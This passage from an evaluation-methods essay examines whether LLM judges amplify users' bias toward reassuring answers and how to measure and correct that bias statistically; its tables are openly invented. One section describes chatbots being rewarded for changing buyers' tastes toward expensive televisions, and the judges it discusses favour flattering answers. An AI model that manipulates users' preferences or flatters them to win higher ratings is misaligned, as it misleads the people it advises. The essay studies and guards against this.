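A ratio of 0 means that the judge has no average error, and 1 means that it matches the human error. Above 1 the judge has amplified the error, and below 0 it has inverted it. A ratio between 0 and 1 means that it makes a smaller error in the same direction. The table gives invented averages for the two answers about the slides:

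| | Reassuring answer | Candid answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's forecast, F | 82 | 70 | +12 |
| Judge's forecast, J | 85 | 68 | +17 |
| Later rating, H | 60 | 66 | −6 |
| Human error, F − H | +22 | +4 | +18 |
| Judge's error, J − H | +25 | +2 | +23 |

The judge's average error across both answers is 13.5 points and the human one is 13, a ratio of 1.04. But training depends on the gap between the answers, and the errors there differ more. Human forecasts overstate the reassuring answer's rating relative to the other answer's by 18 points, and the judge's forecasts overstate it by 23, a ratio of about 1.28. The judge rates the reassuring answer 17 points higher than the other, although users later rate it 6 points lower. Replacing the judge with the users' own forecasts wouldn't solve the problem, because those favour the reassuring answer too.

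With many questions and kinds of answer, researchers can estimate these differences by fitting the same statistical model to F, J and H separately. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, did something similar with people's and judges' choices between scientific answers. People were 1.8 percentage points more likely to choose an answer if its citations were one standard deviation more varied, while four open models were 5.2 to 7.5 points more likely. The study had no later ratings, so it can't show whether the people or the models were closer to what readers would eventually find useful.

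### How precise the ratio is

For planning, *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* gives a rough idea of how much forecasting errors vary. When participants predicted their negative feelings for the coming week and rated the week afterwards, the errors had a standard deviation of about 26 points out of 100. Ratings of advice may vary less or more than ratings of a week.

Suppose the human and judge errors in the slides study both have a standard deviation of 26, and the difference between the two forecasts, J − F, has one of 20. The usual way to get a confidence interval for a ratio is Fieller's method, which Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, explains. For any candidate ratio R, it checks whether

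mean(J − H) − R × mean(F − H)

is close enough to zero to be due to chance. The interval contains every R that passes. With 100 users per answer, the 95% interval for the ratio of 1.28 runs from 0.97 to 1.80, so the judge might only be matching the human error. With 250 users per answer it runs from 1.07 to 1.56.

Once the human error is clear, researchers do not need later ratings to test whether the judge amplifies it. Subtracting the human error (F − H) from the judge's error (J − H) leaves J − F, which does not depend on the later ratings, H. Researchers on a tight budget could therefore collect later ratings from some users and forecasts from many more.

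The ratio fails when the human error is close to zero. In the same study of everyday feelings, people's forecasts of their negative feelings the next day were on average only 0.2 points below their ratings that evening. If a judge overestimated those feelings by 3 points, the error ratio would be about −16, which indicates a large inverted error. If people's forecasts had instead been 0.2 points too high, the same judge would have a ratio of about +16, which indicates a large amplified error. The difference between those two human results could easily arise by chance.

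Franz shows that when the denominator isn't clearly different from zero, the confidence interval for a ratio has no upper or lower limit. Reporting only the ratios with finite intervals makes those intervals less reliable than they appear. Researchers should always report both errors in points. In this example, the judge overestimates by 3 points and people make almost no error, so the judge didn't inherit its error from their forecasts.

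Averaging a separate ratio for each answer is also a mistake. In the slides example, the ratios are 25/22 = 1.14 and 2/4 = 0.50. Their average is 0.82, which is below 1 even though the judge's error in the comparison is larger than the human one. For a single user whose forecast was exactly right, the ratio is undefined because the human error is zero.

### Why a correlation misleads

The judge's errors (J − H) can correlate with users' errors (F − H) across answers even if the judge inherited nothing, because H is part of both. For example, if a user gives an unexpectedly low rating because she slept badly, both errors go up.

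Suppose a judge ignores the answers and predicts 70 every time. If users' forecasts and later ratings are unrelated and vary equally, the judge's errors and the users' errors will have a correlation of about 0.71. *Proportional Recovery After Stroke* describes the same effect in medical research, where random numbers X and Y produce a correlation of about −0.71 between X and Y − X. The judge's correlation is positive because the later rating, H, is subtracted from both the judge's prediction and the user's forecast.

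Regressing the judge's forecast on the other two numbers avoids having H on both sides:

J = a + b × F + c × H

Here b measures how closely the judge follows users' forecasts among answers that turned out equally satisfying, and c measures how closely it follows their later ratings among answers with the same forecast. An accurate judge has b = 0 and c = 1, while one that copies users' forecasts has b = 1 and c = 0. If the judge's error is always k times the human error, then b = k and c = 1 − k, so the slides example, where k = 1.28, gives b = 1.28 and c = −0.28. Any fixed number of points the judge adds to every answer is included in a and doesn't affect rankings.

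The regression needs many different answers, since two averages can't determine three coefficients. Noise in H, the later rating, also seriously weakens the regression. H measures users' real satisfaction imperfectly, so the coefficient on F partly reflects satisfaction that H misses. The table shows the regression's results for a judge that predicts real satisfaction perfectly. It assumes that real satisfaction and F have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5. Reliability is the share of the variation in H that reflects real satisfaction.

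| Reliability of H | b (should be 0) | c (should be 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

A reliability of 0.4 is fairly typical of a single question in psychology (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016, *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*). With such a question, a perfect judge would appear to copy a third of users' forecasts.

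A larger sample makes this worse, because it makes the biased estimate more precise. Westfall and Yarkoni illustrate the problem with ice cream sales and drownings, which both rise on hot days. Controlling for the recorded temperature removes the link. When they instead controlled for people's ratings of the heat, which had a reliability of 0.4, ice cream sales still seemed to predict drownings in 92% of simulations.

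Noise can also hide part of an error. *The impact of imprecisely measured covariates on estimating gene-environment interactions* finds that the direction of the distortion depends on the signs of the relationships involved. For a judge with a true b of 1.28, a reliability of 0.4 would lower the estimate to about 1.19. In this set-up, noise always moves b towards 1, so both accurate and exaggerating judges look more like copies of the user.

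Asking users for the later rating twice, a few days apart, would help researchers estimate its reliability. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which use repeated measurements to separate real differences from noise. The error ratio doesn't have this problem, because random noise averages out of the mean and only widens the interval. The ratio is the better main result, and the regression can check whether the judge errs on the same answers as users.

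### Finding where the error came from

Even a ratio of exactly 1 could arise by coincidence or because the user and the judge both believed a false statement in the answer. To test for a shared false belief, the researchers could give some users and the judge an expert's assessment of the slides before they forecast. If both errors disappear, the reassuring answer had misled them about the slides.

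Researchers could also ask the judge for a second forecast after telling it how the presentation went, but not how the user felt. Liang and colleagues compared verdicts given before and after an outcome, although their outcomes were simulated. Suppose this information lowers the judge's forecast for the reassuring answer from 85 to 70, and the user later rates the answer 60. Then 15 points of the original error came from overestimating how well the presentation would go, and the other 10 from misjudging how she would feel about how it went.

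An error that remains after this step could come from pretraining, later training, or both. Comparing a base model with its further-trained version can help separate these sources, but the result for one pair may not apply to another. Cho and Koshiyama, for example, found opposite shifts in Qwen and Llama models. Because base models often answer questions badly, researchers could have the model continue a user's review and record the probability it gives to each possible rating.

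A stronger design would train copies on verdicts that the same users gave before and after acting, but start from two base models, as Itzhak and colleagues did when they swapped instruction data. Each combination needs several runs, because chance differences in training can also change a bias. These are invented results, showing how many points each judge's error favours the reassuring answer:

| | Trained on early verdicts | Trained on later verdicts |
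|---|---|---|
| Base model A | 20 | 8 |
| Base model B | 14 | 3 |

On average, early verdicts add 11.5 points to the error, and starting from model A rather than model B adds 5.5. In this case, most of the error would come from the timing of the verdicts and some from the base model.

A judge may have memorised published experiments, so the researchers should also test it on new scenarios and record its forecasts before publishing any of the users' ratings.

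Scoring answers separately can also produce different errors from comparing them side by side, and it isn't clear which works better for judges. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that irrelevant features swayed open models much more when the models compared two answers than when they scored each one alone. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini picked winners between answers whose separate scores differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10 on average. Many of those choices changed when the models judged the same pairs again.

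But similar scores don't always mean similar answers. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports that GPT-5 used only about 20 different values on a scale from 0 to 100, so 67% of pairs were tied. Asking it to compare the answers directly revealed real differences between tied answers. A study of forecasting errors should therefore include both pairs that users later rate equally and pairs that they rate differently. If a judge prefers the reassuring answer in the equal pairs only when it sees both answers, the comparison caused the error.

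To show that the judge shares that error with people, a study must test users the same way. Some users should make forecasts for both answers side by side, then receive one of them at random. They would still give their later ratings after living with only that answer.

### What is wrong with later ratings

So far H has served as the standard, but a later rating has its own errors, including errors of memory. In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, people expected their negative feelings over the next week to average 39.7. At the end of the week they recalled an average of 31.6, but their ratings during the week averaged only 23.7. Their forecasting error was therefore 8 points measured against what they remembered and 16 measured against the ratings they gave at the time.

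This kind of shift also changes the error ratio. If a judge had overestimated the feelings during the week by 20 points, the ratio would be 20/16 = 1.25. Measured against what people remembered, both errors would be 8 points smaller, and the ratio would be 12/8 = 1.5. The judge would seem to exaggerate the human error more, but only because people remembered the week as worse than it had felt.

Users may also blame the advice for bad luck. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023), 692 people judged a decision to go ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated a doctor's decision at 1.81 on average if the operation succeeded and 0.45 if it failed, although the decision and the known risks were the same. Even people who thought the outcome shouldn't count rated the decision higher after a success.

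A presenter whose projector breaks may give good advice a 30 for the same reason. Her rating reflects her satisfaction, but it is a poor measure of the advice. Luck averages out over many users, though slowly for rare disasters. If some advice goes badly wrong for one user in twenty, a sample of 30 users has a 21% chance of including no such case. The researchers should therefore ask separately how satisfied the user is and whether the advice was sensible given what anyone could have known.

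Self-justification can push ratings the other way. Someone who spent $1,860 on a television has a reason to convince herself that she needed it. If she has come to love it, her high rating is accurate, but she may also be defending her choice to the person asking. One test would be to let a random half of buyers return the set for free and ask all buyers for a rating before the return period ends. If buyers who can't return it rate it higher, some of their satisfaction probably comes from having to live with the choice.

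The hardest problem is that an AI system can change what people want. Suppose a chatbot teaches a buyer to notice picture sharpness. She buys the 8K set and rates it 80 a month later. With her old tastes, she would have rated it 60 and liked a cheaper set just as much. A judge that predicted 80 made no error when measured against her actual rating. A developer who trained the chatbot on such ratings would reward it for changing buyers' tastes to suit expensive televisions.

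*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that common training methods can already reward this kind of influence. It compares eight ways of defining what an AI system should aim for when preferences change, and concludes that there may be no definitive answer. Researchers can at least test whether the chatbot changed preferences in their own study. Before the conversation, they could ask buyers what they value, and they could give the same television to a random group who never talked to the chatbot. If the chatbot's users like the television more, either the conversation changed their tastes or they are justifying a choice that the other group didn't make. Asking both groups again what they value would help to distinguish these explanations.

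### Behaviour and repeated ratings

Researchers can reduce some of these problems by recording what people do. Whether a buyer returns a television doesn't depend on her memory or on how she interprets a rating scale. Behaviour is most useful when the advice has a clear aim that the user still holds, such as keeping up an exercise routine. It is a poor measure when people continue with things they don't enjoy or can't easily stop. A user may stay in a job because she is satisfied or because she has found nothing else.

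For experiences that last, repeated ratings work better than a single rating. One question about a new job after three months will mostly capture how the user feels that week and what she happens to remember. The average of short ratings made on random days describes the whole period and contains less noise. In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, the standard deviation of people's errors in predicting negative feelings was 26 points against a single rating at the end of the week, but 18 against the average of ratings made during it. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant result when two answers differ by 10 points, a study would need about 106 users per answer with the single rating and 51 with the average.

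Some of those ratings should still be about the advice itself, since a person's mood depends on many other things. Follow-ups triggered by an event, like those Gebreegziabher and colleagues used, suit advice that leads to a single action. For the slides, the researchers could ask on the evening of the presentation and again a week later.

### Correcting a judge with a small sample

A developer can't wait for later ratings of every answer, but she can use a small sample of them to estimate and remove the judge's average error. One method, prediction-powered inference, does this as follows:

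corrected mean = mean of J over all answers − mean of (J − H) over the answers with later ratings

For yes-or-no labels, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this estimate is correct on average at any sample size. This requires the answers with later ratings to be a random sample, which is hard to get if dissatisfied users are more likely to reply.

Suppose the judge scores 1,000 reassuring answers and 1,000 candid ones, with averages of 85 and 68, and a random sample of users gives later ratings. If the judge overrates the two kinds of answer by an average of 25 and 2 points in that sample, the corrected means are 60 and 66, so the candid answers score higher. If the developer had used the users' forecasts instead of their later ratings, the corrected means would have been 82 and 70, and the judge would have had exactly the same error as the users'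 forecasts.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives a simulated example in which such a correction changes the verdict. A judge that favoured long answers scored a new plain-writing style 0.08 points out of 25 lower than the old style, practically a tie. After a correction based on 15 human ratings for each style, the new style was 1.43 points ahead, close to the true difference of 1.5. When Arawjo repeated the simulation with 60 random samples, the correction changed the verdict in about 63% of them.

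Even a judge that agrees well with people needs this correction. Arawjo also had six models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, score real student essays on four topics. The panel's agreement with human raters was at a level usually called substantial (a weighted kappa of 0.66). Its raw scores showed a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), but the human scores for all the essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). The corrected test, which used 30 human ratings per topic, also found none (p = 0.31).

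How many later ratings a developer needs depends partly on how well the judge predicts them. Arawjo gives the number of human ratings that a corrected judge is worth:

effective sample = n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N))

Here n is the number of answers with human ratings, N is the number the judge scored, and ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ratings. The formula assumes a version of the correction that gives a poor judge's scores less weight, because the simpler version above can add more noise than it removes. With 30 later ratings, 1,000 judge scores and a ρ² of 0.4, the effective sample size is 49.

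Arawjo recommends at least 15 human ratings for each kind of answer, preferably 30, and a ρ² of at least 0.4. Below about 0.2, the judge isn't worth using. Judges may well fall short of 0.4 when predicting later satisfaction. In the web-search study by Wang, Xuan and colleagues, GPT-4o's ρ² was only 0.12 to 0.18, although users' ratings of pages they had just read should be easier to predict than a rating given two weeks later.

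Thirty ratings per answer are enough for the statistics to behave properly but not to detect a small difference. The table gives the later ratings needed per kind of answer for 80% power, if H has a standard deviation of 20 and the judge scores 1,000 answers of each kind:

| True difference in H | No judge | ρ² = 0.16 | ρ² = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 63 | 54 | 39 |
| 6 points | 175 | 151 | 113 |
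| 3 points | 698 | 660 | 581 |

To establish that users prefer the candid answer by 6 points, the developer would need between 113 and 175 later ratings of each kind of answer. The developer would need fewer to show that the judge is wrong, because the judge's error in the comparison is 23 points. If the standard deviation of J − H is 26, about 20 ratings of each kind would be enough, although 30 would be safer.

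The methods above correct average scores, which is enough to compare two chatbots, but training one requires a better score for each answer. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) uses a small sample to learn how judge scores translate into a more expensive measure, then applies that translation to every answer. In the method's basic form, a higher judge score can never translate into a lower corrected score, so it couldn't fix the slides example, where the judge scores the worse answer higher. The method can also account for another feature of the answer, such as its length, so a developer could add how reassuring the answer is.

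She would have to estimate that feature's effect from later ratings instead of assuming that reassurance is bad. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows the risk of such an assumption, using a set of summaries where people scored longer ones higher. Correcting the judge's preference for length reduced the share of the best summaries it found from 52% to 43%. Reassurance may likewise be what a nervous but well-prepared speaker needs.

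A correction can also stop working when the model changes, because a newly trained chatbot may give kinds of answers that the judge overrates more. Landesberg and Narayan therefore test the correction on a few expensive labels from each new model. In their experiment, it worked for three other versions of a chatbot and failed for a deliberately unhelpful one, and the test detected the failure. GPT-5 provided the expensive labels, so nobody has yet shown that the method works with users' later ratings. If the differences between the corrected scores and those ratings had a standard deviation of 20 points, about 32 new ratings would give an 80% chance of detecting an average error of 10 points.
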